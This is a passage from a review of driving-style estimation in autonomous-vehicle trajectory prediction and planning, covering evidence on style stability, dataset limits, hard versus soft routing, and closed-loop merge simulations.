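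None of the five driving experiments that compare a predictor with and without style includes this control. It would be especially easy to add for Zheng and colleagues' method, where the researcher would only have to shuffle the learned vectors among the vehicles. It would take minutes for Wang and colleagues' formula, and the real labels would probably give better predictions than random ones, because random groups of drivers should all have nearly the same α and κ.

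On current evidence, a style label probably reduces a modern predictor's average error by a few per cent at most, unless the label is based on a longer observation than the predictor receives. DSG-TP reports larger gains, which could raise that estimate if they remained in a comparison with an equally large component trained on shuffled labels.

### Why average error can hide a dangerous mistake

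A lower average error, even in a well-controlled comparison, wouldn't show that a style-aware predictor is safer. Dangerous manoeuvres are rare, so they barely affect the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vehicle in 2,000 makes a dangerous manoeuvre after appearing to drive cautiously. Without style information, the prediction error is 1.5 metres for ordinary vehicles and 4 metres for the dangerous ones. Adding style reduces the error for ordinary vehicles to 1.4 metres. But the model assigns the dangerous vehicles to the wrong expert because they had looked cautious, and the prediction error for them rises to 12 metres.

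All three measures would favour the model that is three times worse in the only cases where someone might get hurt. The average error falls from 1.501 to 1.405 metres, a 6% improvement, and even the RMSE falls from about 1.50 to 1.43 metres. The miss rate can rise by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Averages can hide benefits for the same reason. *AMEND*, for example, helped far more on the hardest 1% of cases than overall. So the size of the average gain doesn't show whether knowing the style helps with rare drivers, or whether using it is safe.

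Displacement error also ignores direction. A predicted path that ends 5 metres beyond an oncoming car's real position scores the same as one that ends 5 metres short of it, but only the second is likely to make the automated car turn into the oncoming car's path. Only a closed-loop test, in which the automated car acts on the prediction, would show how the outcomes differ.

The test sets are in any case too small and contain too little dangerous driving to answer the question. In a test of 145 vehicles, the smallest size consistent with Zheng and colleagues' figures, a manoeuvre that one driver in 2,000 makes would most likely not occur. DSG-TP's 1,830 cases of emergency braking are much more useful because they form a separate group of dangerous manoeuvres that is large enough to measure, but Ding and colleagues don't divide them by estimated style. Anyone designing a planner that depends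 on style labels needs to know how large the error is when a driver labelled conservative does something aggressive, and none of the five experiments reports that figure.

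## Is driving style a stable trait that can be measured?

A style label can help predict a driver's next few seconds only if the style lasts longer than the movement used to infer it. Zheng and colleagues assume that it does, since their model keeps each driver's style fixed within a recorded trajectory. This is plausible over the nine seconds of a Waymo track, because few drivers change style that quickly. But nine seconds of movement may not be enough to identify a driver's style, and two methods may not give the same answer.

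### A day of driving in Chengdu

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics*, tested whether driving style is stable over a day, using the position records of 34,167 ride-hailing drivers in Chengdu, China. They used k-means clustering to group drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious by the average and variability of their speed, acceleration and deceleration. They clustered rush hour, the quieter hours and the night separately, so each label compares a driver with others in similar traffic. This matters because the "cautious" drivers at night averaged 9.35 m/s, faster than the "normal" drivers in rush hour, who averaged 7.81 m/s.

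Of the 3,130 drivers who worked in all three periods (about 9% of the total), only 31.79% kept one style throughout, while 3.93% changed greatly, for example from aggressive to cautious. The rest moved between neighbouring styles. Liu and colleagues consider most of these changes slight and call most drivers relatively stable.

Whether 31.79% is high or low depends on how often the labels would match by chance. The last column of this table gives that rate, calculated as if every driver got a new random label in each period, in the proportions Liu and colleagues found for that period.

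| Style over the three periods | Observed | With random labels |
|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | 31.79% | 18% |
| Changed, but only between neighbouring styles | 64.28% | 57% |
| Aggressive in one period and cautious in another | 3.93% | 25% |

The labels are clearly better than random, mostly because so few drivers went from one extreme to the other. Part of this consistency may come from the car, since a driver probably kept the same one all day and cars differ in how well they accelerate and brake.

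Some of the changes must also be measurement error. If a driver's style never changed but each label had only a 70% chance of being right, the driver would get the same label in all three periods only about 35% of the time. The Chengdu result therefore fits steady drivers with unreliable labels about as well as changeable drivers with accurate ones, and both are equally bad for a predictor that has to use the label.

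Liu and colleagues also report that 13.3% of drivers stayed high-risk and 18.3% stayed low-risk, which leaves almost nobody who stayed normal, even though "normal" was the largest group in every period. The figures make sense only if "low-risk" includes the normal drivers. All the data come from one day, Tuesday 1 November 2016, so they can't show whether a driver who was aggressive that day was also aggressive on other days.

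### Differences between drivers and within them

Experiments that repeat the same drive give a cleaner estimate. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive a simulated motorway up to four times each, for about eight minutes at a time. Differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the main outcomes.

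This share is also the correlation between two drives by the same person, once the effects of the experimental conditions are removed. At 65%, and assuming the measure follows a bell curve, a driver in the most aggressive fifth on one drive has about a 53% chance of being in that fifth on the next, compared with 20% if the labels were random. So the measure reflects a real trait, but even eight minutes of driving on a fixed route identify it only moderately well.

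In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), eleven drivers in real cars followed an automated car that repeated the same programme of accelerating, cruising and braking up to 12 times. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeated observations are needed to separate variation within each driver from lasting differences between drivers. The two car-following models they fitted to the runs predicted too narrow a range of behaviour and missed persistent disturbances.

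*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites a study in which fluctuations in car-following came mainly from inconsistency within individual drivers rather than from differences between them. Chen and colleagues mention a road experiment in which the same driver behaved quite differently from one high-speed run to the next.

These findings can all be true, because an average over several minutes is much steadier than a measurement from a single moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers' usual headways vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and that each driver's headway fluctuates around the usual value with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. Differences between drivers then account for only 31% of the variance in single-moment measurements, but 82% if each measurement averages ten well-separated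 moments. A predictor on the road is much closer to the single-moment case, because it has only three seconds of video, and Zhang and Sun found that a driver's deviations persist for about five seconds.

Some drivers are also more consistent than others. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* measured how much each of 20 drivers' behaviour varied, using the same vehicle throughout. Most of the "mild" drivers varied little. Of the four who varied most, three were in the "normal" group and one was in the "dynamic" group. If this holds more widely, a "mild" label predicts a driver's next action better than a "normal" one does, and a model that attaches the same confidence to every label will be too confident about some drivers or not confident enough about others.

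### Styles that change during a drive

Some researchers have dropped the idea of one style per driver. Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives*, give each short piece of a drive its own style. They recorded 17 people in a simulator for 4.82 hours in total and cut the recordings into 2,763 segments, which average about six seconds. They then sorted the segments into five types:

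- driving straight at medium speed
- turning left at medium speed
- driving straight slowly while gently decelerating
- driving straight fast while decelerating rapidly
- turning right while accelerating rapidly

Each type has a risk index, r, based on its speeds, accelerations and turning rates. A change from type i to type j also has a risk:

Rᵢⱼ = rⱼ · |rⱼ − rᵢ| · log(1/pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that a segment of type j follows one of type i. A change counts as risky if it leads to a risky type, if the two types differ greatly in risk, or if it is rare. For example, a change from slow, gentle deceleration (r = 0.237) to fast, rapid deceleration (r = 0.483) has a probability of only 0.0045, and its risk is 0.483 × 0.246 × 5.40, or about 0.64. Staying in the same type has zero risk.

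A segment's style score combines three rescaled risks. The segment's own risk has a weight of 0.22, and the risks of the changes into and out of it have a weight of 0.39 each. Two thresholds divide the scores into cautious, normal and aggressive. Of the 2,763 segments, 38% were cautious, 46% normal and 16% aggressive.

These labels mostly describe the manoeuvre. About 72% of the fast-deceleration segments were labelled aggressive and none cautious, while 90% of the slow-deceleration segments were labelled cautious. Nearly 97% of the right turns were labelled normal. Someone who knew only the type of manoeuvre could guess the label correctly at least 70% of the time. This is almost inevitable because the method uses the average risk of each type rather than the risk of the individual segment. Two drivers who perform the same three types of manoeuvre in the same order get the same score for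 the middle one, however hard each brakes.

The score also depends on the next segment, which isn't available at prediction time. It would be fine for reviewing a finished drive, but using it as an input to a forecast would be label leakage.

Zheng, Kang and colleagues still believe that each driver has a stable long-term style beneath these changes. They classify four of the 17 drivers as aggressive overall. Those four had many more high-risk segments than the others and finished the route sooner. The researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory, and the data cover only about 17 minutes of driving per person. Most drivers were cautious at the start and end of the route and less so in the middle, so the first minute alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the rest.

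Whether style is constant within a trajectory depends partly on how style is defined. If it means a driver's habits, it probably is constant over nine seconds, but a label based on those nine seconds may not capture it. A label for how somebody is driving now is easier to get right, but it can change with the next manoeuvre. A segment was followed by another of the same type only 41–63% of the time, depending on the type.

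### When methods disagree about the same driver

If driving style is a trait, different ways of measuring it should roughly agree. *DISC* (Senthil Kumar, Thalapanane et al., 2025) allows a comparison because it collected questionnaire answers and driving data from the same 110 people. They answered 50 questions from the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, which scores people on eight styles, including risky, angry, patient and careful. They then drove in virtual reality through up to 12 scenarios, each lasting 30 to 45 seconds. Most scenarios were based on common types of crash, such as a car running a red light or a deer crossing the road.

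TDBM uses a vehicle's movement to predict how people would rate its driver. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to the recordings, it gave the labels "threatening", "timid" or "reckless" to some participants who had described themselves as patient. The "timid" label is puzzling because their paper also reports that TDBM found no timid driving in DISC.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the crash scenarios distorted the movement, which is plausible because almost anyone will brake or swerve hard to avoid a pedestrian. If a patient person's movements look reckless in an emergency, a label based on them reflects the emergency rather than the person's driving style. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people may not know how they drive or may prefer not to say. Senthil Kumar and colleagues found that 83.2% of participants picked at least one style for themselves that was among their top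 two from the questionnaire. This shows that people describe themselves consistently, but not that they drive the way they describe.

The link between the questionnaire and the driving was moderate at best. When another car suddenly cut in, people with higher "high-velocity" scores tended to drive faster (a correlation of 0.41, or about 17% of the variance in speed). But "angry" drivers were slower (−0.34), and "patient" drivers were slightly faster (0.12). In the scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, the high-velocity drivers drove slowly.

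All eight styles had linear correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 with acceleration and jerk, the features that many style labels depend on. This may understate the connection, because each quantity was summed over the whole scenario. If the sums were signed, hard braking and hard acceleration would cancel out.

Statistical methods don't identify a definite set of styles either. For *Driving style diversity in highway weaving areas*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025) filmed 12,707 vehicles by drone at seven places in China where motorway traffic merges and diverges within a short distance. A Gaussian mixture fitted best with seven clusters, which they merged into three styles partly because earlier studies had used three. They classified 23.5% of the vehicles as aggressive, 58.9% as moderate and 17.6% as conservative. For 10.8% of the vehicles, the most likely cluster had a probability below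 60%.

Merging the clusters took some judgement. One of the "aggressive" clusters had an average speed of only 57.5 km/h, the lowest of all seven, while the "conservative" cluster averaged 68.5 km/h, slightly above the overall mean. The latter counted as conservative because its sideways acceleration was very low. A method based mainly on speed could easily have swapped the two labels.

A more serious problem is that the sizes of the seven clusters in the published tables are identical, in the same order, to the numbers of vehicles at the seven sites. Seven matches can't be a coincidence, so either somebody copied the wrong column or each cluster is one of the sites. The second explanation would contradict the paper's figures for each site, which show a mix of styles. Those figures don't fit the totals either, because weighting them by the number of vehicles gives 7.5% conservative drivers,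 not the 17.6% reported overall. The study is reasonable evidence that driving styles overlap, but its exact percentages need correcting or explaining.

### Traffic, lorries and empty roads

Many of these disagreements arise because the features used to measure style also depend on other things, most obviously traffic density. In Chengdu, 16% of drivers were aggressive in rush hour and 28% at night, when the roads were clearer. Liu and colleagues suggest that more professional drivers work at night and hurry to earn more, so the increase may partly reflect a different mix of drivers.

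The drone study found the opposite pattern. At its busiest sites, with average headways below 1.3 seconds, 22% of vehicles were aggressive, compared with 13% at the quietest. A single correction for density therefore wouldn't work for both kinds of road.

A driver's headway also depends on the vehicle ahead. In the simulator experiment of Chen and colleagues, raising the share of automated trucks in the background traffic from 20% to 80% reduced the time people spent following with a gap of less than 1.5 seconds from 28.5% to 18.1%. People left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and neither gap changed, but the share of their following time spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. A style label based on headway would wrongly suggest that they had become more cautious. Chen and colleagues also cite older road studies in which people followed trucks more closely than cars, so a developer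 can't assume which way to adjust headway for the type of vehicle ahead.

A car that records driving data may change how the drivers around it behave. *MetaFollower* (2024) cites a study of Waymo's data in which people following an automated car kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly than people following a human driver. Labeling driving style by headway would make those followers look more aggressive, while labeling it by changes in speed would make them look calmer.

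Measured driving style also varies with the type of vehicle. Yuan and colleagues classed 35.8% of heavy vehicles and 16.1% of cars as conservative, and 8.7% of heavy vehicles and 25.1% of cars as aggressive. These shares roughly match the study's totals, unlike those for the sites, but they rest on only 346 heavy vehicles. A loaded lorry can't accelerate or swerve like a car, so even an impatient lorry driver can easily produce a track that is classed as conservative. Professional drivers may also be more careful. Comparing lorries only with other lorries would remove most of the mechanical effect, but it would leave few examples of each style.

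The road may have the largest effect on measured driving style. In the drone study, 65.7% of vehicles were classified as aggressive at one site and 0.8% at another, and the two sites are unlikely to attract such different drivers. Even two sites with the same lane layout, the same 100 km/h design speed and similar shares of merging traffic differed, at 65.7% and 23.4%. Either something local caused the difference or the clustering is unstable.

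The features that distinguish drivers also depend on the type of road. In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for cars that imitate their owner's driving, time to collision and lane-change frequency varied more between drivers on motorways, while acceleration varied more in cities. A style estimate made on a motorway may therefore be of little use in a city.

TDBM also labels a vehicle "threatening" by default when it has no neighbours, as on an empty road. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their results towards "threatening" in proportion to the number of such vehicles. The default could also apply on a busy road if a parked van hid the neighbours from the car's sensors. A probability for each style would handle this better, because without evidence it could stay at that style's share of the general population.

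Researchers can adjust for some of this if they know the context. *StyleDrive* (2025), a dataset for style-aware driving, lowers the threshold for "aggressive" at a roundabout entrance when other vehicles are likely to merge, so the same moderately assertive entry can count as normal on an empty roundabout and aggressive on a busy one. *Low-Cost System for Automatic Recognition of Driving Pattern in Assessing Interurban Mobility* (2026) reports that context also improved an in-car classifier. The classifier distinguished two styles with 92.43% accuracy, but accuracy fell by 9% without data on time and by 13% without time or location. The context may have helped the system judge the driving fairly, or it may have revealed who was driving if different people drove at different times and places.

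### Drivers missing from the datasets

Zheng and colleagues applied TDBM to DISC and to three datasets of everyday traffic. They treat its labels as a scale from "aggressive" to "timid", on which "threatening" is slightly more aggressive than average and "careful" slightly less. TDBM found no "aggressive", "cautious" or "timid" driving in any of the four datasets, so the results include neither end of the scale.

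The absence of extreme drivers could be real in the three datasets of everyday traffic, but it is unlikely in DISC, because its scenarios were designed to be dangerous and some of its participants scored highly for risky or angry driving. If TDBM finds no aggressive drivers even there, the method is probably wrong. The nuScenes results also suggest a measurement problem, since nearly all the test vehicles counted as "reckless", which can't be true of ordinary city traffic.

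The datasets may still be incomplete. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's recordings with traffic they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2023. They concluded that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and too little abrupt braking.

Most of that evidence concerns robotaxis. The researchers examined 38 cases in which the automated cars in Phoenix slowed to a stop behind another vehicle and 13 in which they changed lanes. Both maneuvers differed from those in the Waymo data by more than the Waymo examples differed from one another. But Waymo recorded its data before 2021, and robotaxi software has changed since then, so this difference is only weak evidence about human drivers.

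For human drivers, the evidence comes from queues at traffic lights. Zhang, Chung and colleagues measured the time between successive cars crossing the line after the light turned green. They found no significant difference between Waymo's data and their own 110 measurements from Phoenix. They then compared Waymo's data with a larger set that Lin and Thomas had published in 2005, from traffic cameras at three American intersections:

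| Place in the queue | Traffic cameras (seconds) | Waymo data (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 | 2.89 | +25% |
| 3rd | 2.11 | 2.49 | +18% |
| 4th | 1.99 | 2.15 | +8% |
| 5th | 1.89 | 2.17 | +15% |
| 6th | 1.86 | 2.21 | +19% |

The Waymo headways were longer at every position, and all five differences were statistically significant. The cause could be Waymo's processing, the choice of intersections, or a change in how people drive since 2005. The table is therefore only moderate evidence that Waymo's data make human drivers look calmer than they are.

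However, there is a good technical reason to suspect the processing. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position at a given moment from sensor data recorded before and after that moment, which smooths the track. Zhang, Chung and colleagues warn that this can suppress abrupt braking, delays in starting and sideways wobble during lane changes. Those details would distinguish aggressive drivers from moderate ones, so smoothing could make the two look alike even if the dataset contains plenty of both.

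The clips are also too short to show habits. Waymo's interaction data come in 20-second segments, which become nine-second scenarios for the forecasting task, so no driver appears at a second junction or in a second queue. The raw data also lack much of the context, since 71.7% of traffic-signal states are unknown or absent, according to a finding cited by Zhang, Chung and colleagues. Without the signal state, a researcher often can't tell whether a driver braked hard for a red light or for no visible reason, and so can't separate the driver's style from the situation.

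## What happens when a planner relies on the style estimate?

A planner with an estimate of how other drivers tend to behave can merge into traffic where a planner without one would have to wait. But the estimate can also make a dangerous gap look safe.

### Why style is worth knowing

Suppose an automated car is on a slip road and the only gap is just ahead of another car. If that car's driver doesn't ease off to keep the gap open, the automated car has to abandon the merge or brake hard. A planner with an estimate of the driver's style can accept a smaller gap ahead of a cautious driver, give way early to an aggressive one at a junction, or keep a longer distance from one who is likely to brake late.

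Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of drivers are aggressive and refuse to yield 60% of the time, while the other 90% are cautious and refuse 2% of the time. The planner merges only if the risk of a refusal is below 5%. If it treats every driver as aggressive, it estimates a 60% risk and never merges in dense traffic. If it uses the average risk for every driver, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%, it still never merges. A planner that knew each driver's style for certain could merge ahead of the 90% who are cautious, at a risk of 2%.

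Roboticists call the first outcome the frozen robot problem. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, attribute it to planners that predict everyone else's movement first and then plan around it, as if the car had no influence on other drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes this kind of driving as physically safe but defensive and opaque.

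A predicted path may not contain the information the planner needs. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) points out that a conservative and an aggressive driver can have similar predicted paths until the automated car approaches the intersection. Until then, neither the driver nor the automated car has to give way to the other. This is a decent argument for giving the planner the style estimate as well as the predicted paths.

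### Simulated lane changes

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured how much a planner could gain from knowing other drivers' styles. In their simulation, an automated car had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule, with parameters between "timid" and "aggressive" values.

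The study compared four planners that searched for a good plan in much the same way but had different information. One knew every driver's exact parameters, which no real car could, so it set an upper limit on performance. Another assumed all drivers were normal. The other two used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about each driver and gives more weight to those that predict the driver's movement well. One of these planned with the single best guess and the other with the whole set.

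Compared with assuming that all drivers were normal, perfect knowledge of their driving styles halved either the delay or the hard braking. At an average of 0.5 hard-braking events per run, the car reached the lane 9.0 seconds sooner. When it had to reach the lane in 10 seconds on average, there were 0.40 fewer hard-braking events per run.

A real planner could get more of this benefit when drivers' traits were correlated. When the traits were independent, planning with the whole set of guesses recovered about half the benefit, while planning with only the best guess was barely better than assuming normal drivers. When a single aggressiveness value determined all the traits, both methods recovered the full benefit. Sunberg and colleagues explain that most cars were cruising near their preferred speed, which revealed that speed but little about how the driver would react to the automated car.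 A style label based on speed has the same weakness, because it helps with merging only if drivers who like to go fast are also less willing to make room.

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) extended the experiment. The car now had 1,000 metres to reach the lane, and a run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. Planning with the full uncertainty about each driver typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%, compared with two simpler planners. The first assumed that every driver was normal, so it often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. The second assumed that each driver's traits changed at random from moment to moment, so its plans did not allow for learning those traits. It could be very safe, but it reached the lane in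 at most 80% of runs.

Planning with the average estimate for each driver usually worked better than both of these, but it was still overconfident. The car often succeeded by driving less safely, because the planner didn't account for how uncertain the estimates were.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and their simulations favoured style inference. The planners inferred traits using the same formulas that moved the other cars, no driver changed style, and crashes were impossible. No driver really refused to yield, either. With the published parameters and both cars at 25 m/s, a timid driver would brake at about 2.3 m/s² if the automated car cut in 30 metres ahead. An aggressive driver would accept the same gap and even accelerate slightly. The experiments therefore measured the value of knowing which drivers would have to brake hard, not which drivers would block the merge.

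### Acting to find out

Watching other cars is a slow way to learn their drivers' styles, because most people drive alike in steady traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a planner that provokes a revealing reaction. At each step it tries to maximise

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r

where b is the set of probabilities the car gives to each type of driver, H is the entropy of those probabilities, r is the car's ordinary reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that reward counts. Entropy measures uncertainty. If there are two equally likely types of driver, it is 1 bit, and a reaction that changes the probabilities to 90% and 10% reduces it to 0.47 bits. The planner therefore prefers actions to which different drivers would respond differently.

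In simulation, the car probed other drivers by nudging towards their lane, braking in front of them, or inching into an intersection. The researchers then tested it with eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. The car identified whether a driver was attentive or distracted by a phone game more accurately by probing than by watching, and it backed off when the driver didn't respond to the nudge. The experiment didn't test whether probing can separate cautious drivers from aggressive ones.

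The slip-road example shows why it might. Suppose drivers respond to a nudge as they would to a real merge. If the driver makes room, the probability of "aggressive" falls from 10% to 4.3%, and the risk of a later refusal falls to 4.5%, just below the planner's limit. If the driver doesn't make room, the probability of "aggressive" rises to 77%.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports that probing beat passive learning in simulation, again with a fixed human model. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car on a slip road speeds up to test the drivers on the main road. In one run, it merged ahead of a more conservative driver further back rather than an aggressive one nearby. When all the drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it merged.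 The drivers' styles differed in their headway settings, which made them much easier to tell apart than real styles would be.

### Closed-loop results from 2026

The most useful recent numbers come from Mustafa and colleagues, who simulated merges and left turns in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. They compared five planners that used the same prediction model and basic planning method. The full version of the planner predicts several possible reactions to each candidate action and updates their probabilities as the imagined scene unfolds.

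| Futures the planner considers | Merged into next lane | Collisions, slip road | Time to merge, slip road | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each possible action | 75% | 0% | 8.3 s | 0% | 5% |
| The same, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 9.1 s | 10% | 30% |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each action | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 s | 10% | 20% |
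| Reactions to the car's previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 7.8 s | 5% | 10% |
| Several, ignoring the car's influence | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 s | 5% | 15% |

The planner that ignored the car's influence was the slowest on the slip road and still collided in 10% of runs. The planner that kept only the most likely reaction, which is the closest of these designs to hard routing, merged fastest but collided in 20% of runs.

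The samples are small. With 20 runs per scenario, a 20% collision rate is four collisions. If that planner and the full version were equally risky, all four would still fall on that planner's side about one time in 20. The merge rates in the first column are also impossible with 20 runs, though they fit 16 exactly. The model never assigns a style label, either. The experiment supports using drivers' reactions to distinguish the willing from the unwilling, which is related to estimating style but requires no categories.

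### How a dangerous driver disappears from the plan

Go back to the slip road, where 10% of drivers are aggressive. The car sees the other driver moving smoothly in dense traffic, which has a probability of 0.8 for a cautious driver and 0.6 for an aggressive one. Bayes' rule gives

P(aggressive | smooth) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 7.7%

Smooth driving is weak evidence because in dense traffic even an aggressive driver has little room to do anything else. A predictor that keeps both styles gives a risk of refusal of

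0.077 × 60% + 0.923 × 2% = 6.5%

This risk is above the 5% limit, so the car waits. With hard routing, only the cautious expert predicts the driver's motion, and the estimated risk is 2%, so the car merges. The planner merges only because the router discarded a 7.7% possibility that accounted for most of the danger.

Over 1,000 such merges, the planner would predict 20 refusals, but about 65 would occur. Roughly 46 of them would come from aggressive drivers labeled "cautious". Because 90% of drivers are cautious, a router that picks the more likely style would have chosen that label before any observation. A predictor that kept both styles would need three independent observations of smooth driving to bring the risk below the limit, to 4.6%.

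*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planning in general: methods that assume the most probable behaviour often fail to handle rare but dangerous behaviour. Its system keeps aggressive, neutral and yielding modes for each interaction. However, the paper tests the system's driving only in a case study with replayed traffic and gives no collision rates, so it's impossible to tell how much the extra modes helped.

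A larger experiment provides weaker evidence for keeping several futures than its main results suggest. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested six learned predictors in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. The car collided in 10–16% of scenes with a planner that used only each road user's most probable path, and in 2–8% with one that prepared for several paths. But when both planners received perfect predictions, consisting of the one path each road user really took, the collision rates were 12% and 2%. The gap was just as large when there were no alternative futures to discard, so much of it must come from other features of the two planners.

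### Five ways to be wrong

None of these experiments includes a planner that acts on predictions from separate style experts, so they can't show how often misrouting would cause a crash. The failures below have different causes, and a more accurate style classifier would fix only some of them.

A router can commit too early. Suppose the driver on the main road first drives smoothly and then closes the gap twice, and that closing the gap is five times as likely from an aggressive driver. If each observation is independent, the estimates change as follows:

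| Observed so far | Probability of "aggressive" | Risk of refusal, both styles | Risk of refusal, hard routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 7.8% | 2% |
| Smooth driving | 7.7% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Closes the gap once | 29% | 19% | 2% |
| Closes the gap again | 68% | 41% | 60% |

After the first warning, the true risk has nearly tripled, but hard routing still gives 2% because "cautious" is still the more likely label. After the second, its estimate jumps to 60%, and a car that has already started to merge may have to brake suddenly. A router that fixed its label after the first observation would keep giving 2%. The delay and the jump follow from the arithmetic of hard routing, but their size depends on the invented numbers.

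A cautious driver can also act out of character. In the example, about 18 of the 65 refusals come from truly cautious drivers, so even a perfect style classifier would not eliminate them. The 2% refusal rate for cautious drivers is an average over situations. A normally patient driver may refuse far more often when late for a flight or about to miss an exit, and individual drivers' behavior varies enough to make this plausible. If the cautious expert returns only its few most probable paths, it may omit the refusal. The planner then gets no warning of the risk, even though the style label is correct.

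The aggressive expert can also be wrong because it has learned from too few cases. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* notes that common behaviour dominates training. Soft routing doesn't solve this. Suppose the true refusal rate is 60%, but the aggressive expert has seen only ten relevant encounters. There is about a one-in-six chance that four or fewer of those ten drivers refused. The expert would then put the rate at 40% or less, and the combined risk would fall below 5%. The planner would merge even though the model had kept both styles and given each the right probability. With 100 encounters, an error this large would be very unlikely. The shortage of examples is well documented, but the danger to planners is an inference.

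Deliberate deception is the most speculative of the five. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models a lane change as two-way communication, in which each car's movements influence what the other driver believes. A driver could presumably use those movements to mislead an automated car. The easiest trick would be to act aggressively whenever the car tries to merge, because people gain by seeming aggressive if the car gives way to aggressive drivers. This would mostly just delay the car. It would be more dangerous for a driver to appear to make room and then close the gap, for instance to stage a crash for the insurance money. None of the closed-loop experiments described here includes a driver who tries to deceive the car.

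The car's own behaviour can also change the other driver's. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's state stays fixed, but they acknowledge that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when the car probes their reactions. Probing would then make the estimate it produces out of date. A predictor can also overestimate the car's influence on other drivers. In the slip-road test of Mustafa and colleagues, the three simpler planners that accounted for other drivers' reactions collided in 15–25% of runs, which the researchers attribute to overestimating how cooperative drivers would be. There is therefore simulated evidence that misjudging reactions can cause harm, but none that the car changes a driver's style.

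### Unequal costs of the two labelling errors

Calling a cautious driver aggressive usually costs the car a gap. Calling an aggressive driver cautious can cost a crash. Let W be the cost of waiting when the driver would have yielded, and C the cost of merging when the driver refuses. If r is the risk of refusal, merging is the better choice when rC < (1 − r)W, which means

r < W / (W + C)

A 5% limit therefore implies that C is 19 times W. That ratio might be reasonable if a refusal usually means an abandoned merge and some hard braking. If refusals often led to crashes, the limit would have to be far lower.

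With C at 19W, labelling an aggressive driver cautious makes the car merge when it should wait. Merging has an expected loss of 0.6 × 19W = 11.4W and waiting has one of 0.4W, so the mistake adds 11W. Labelling a cautious driver aggressive makes the car wait, with an expected loss of 0.98W, when merging would have had one of 0.38W. This mistake adds only 0.6W, about 18 times less. The planner should therefore treat a driver as cautious only when the probability that the driver is cautious is at least about 95%. A hard router with two styles switches at 50%, which would be right only if the two mistakes added equal losses.

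Sunberg and Kochenderfer reached a similar conclusion from simulations. They varied the spread of the simulated drivers' parameters while keeping the planner's assumed spread fixed. Performance fell significantly when drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. They recommend assuming a wider range of drivers than is likely to be present.

But caution has its own risks. A car that keeps waiting may run out of slip road, and drivers behind may not expect it to stop. Sunberg and colleagues cite a study in which automated cars had driven 1.2 million miles without being legally responsible for an accident, yet had a higher accident rate than conventional vehicles. In two of the 2020 simulations, a heavier penalty for unsafe events did not make the runs safer. Hard-braking events per kilometre did fall, so this is probably because the more cautious car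 spent longer on the road.

Test scores can also penalise slow driving far too heavily relative to collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used scoring rule that multiplies a car's score by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.70 each time it drives too slowly. Two slow stretches therefore lower the score more than one collision. A developer who chose a style threshold to maximise that score could end up with a car that takes far too many risks.

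### Better predictions don't always mean better driving

A style label that reduces displacement error might still make the car drive worse. An open-loop test scores each prediction against a recording, so a mistake never affects what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a bad prediction can put the car in a position that no human driver in the recordings reached, and the next prediction has to start from there.

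Wang and colleagues compared published results for complete driving systems. Across seven systems, the displacement error of the car's own planned path had no significant relationship with its closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures they list give about −0.14. An open-loop score that also accounts for collisions, staying on the road and progress correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score, at 0.90 across eight systems. These results concern plans for the car itself, so they apply only indirectly to predictions of other drivers.

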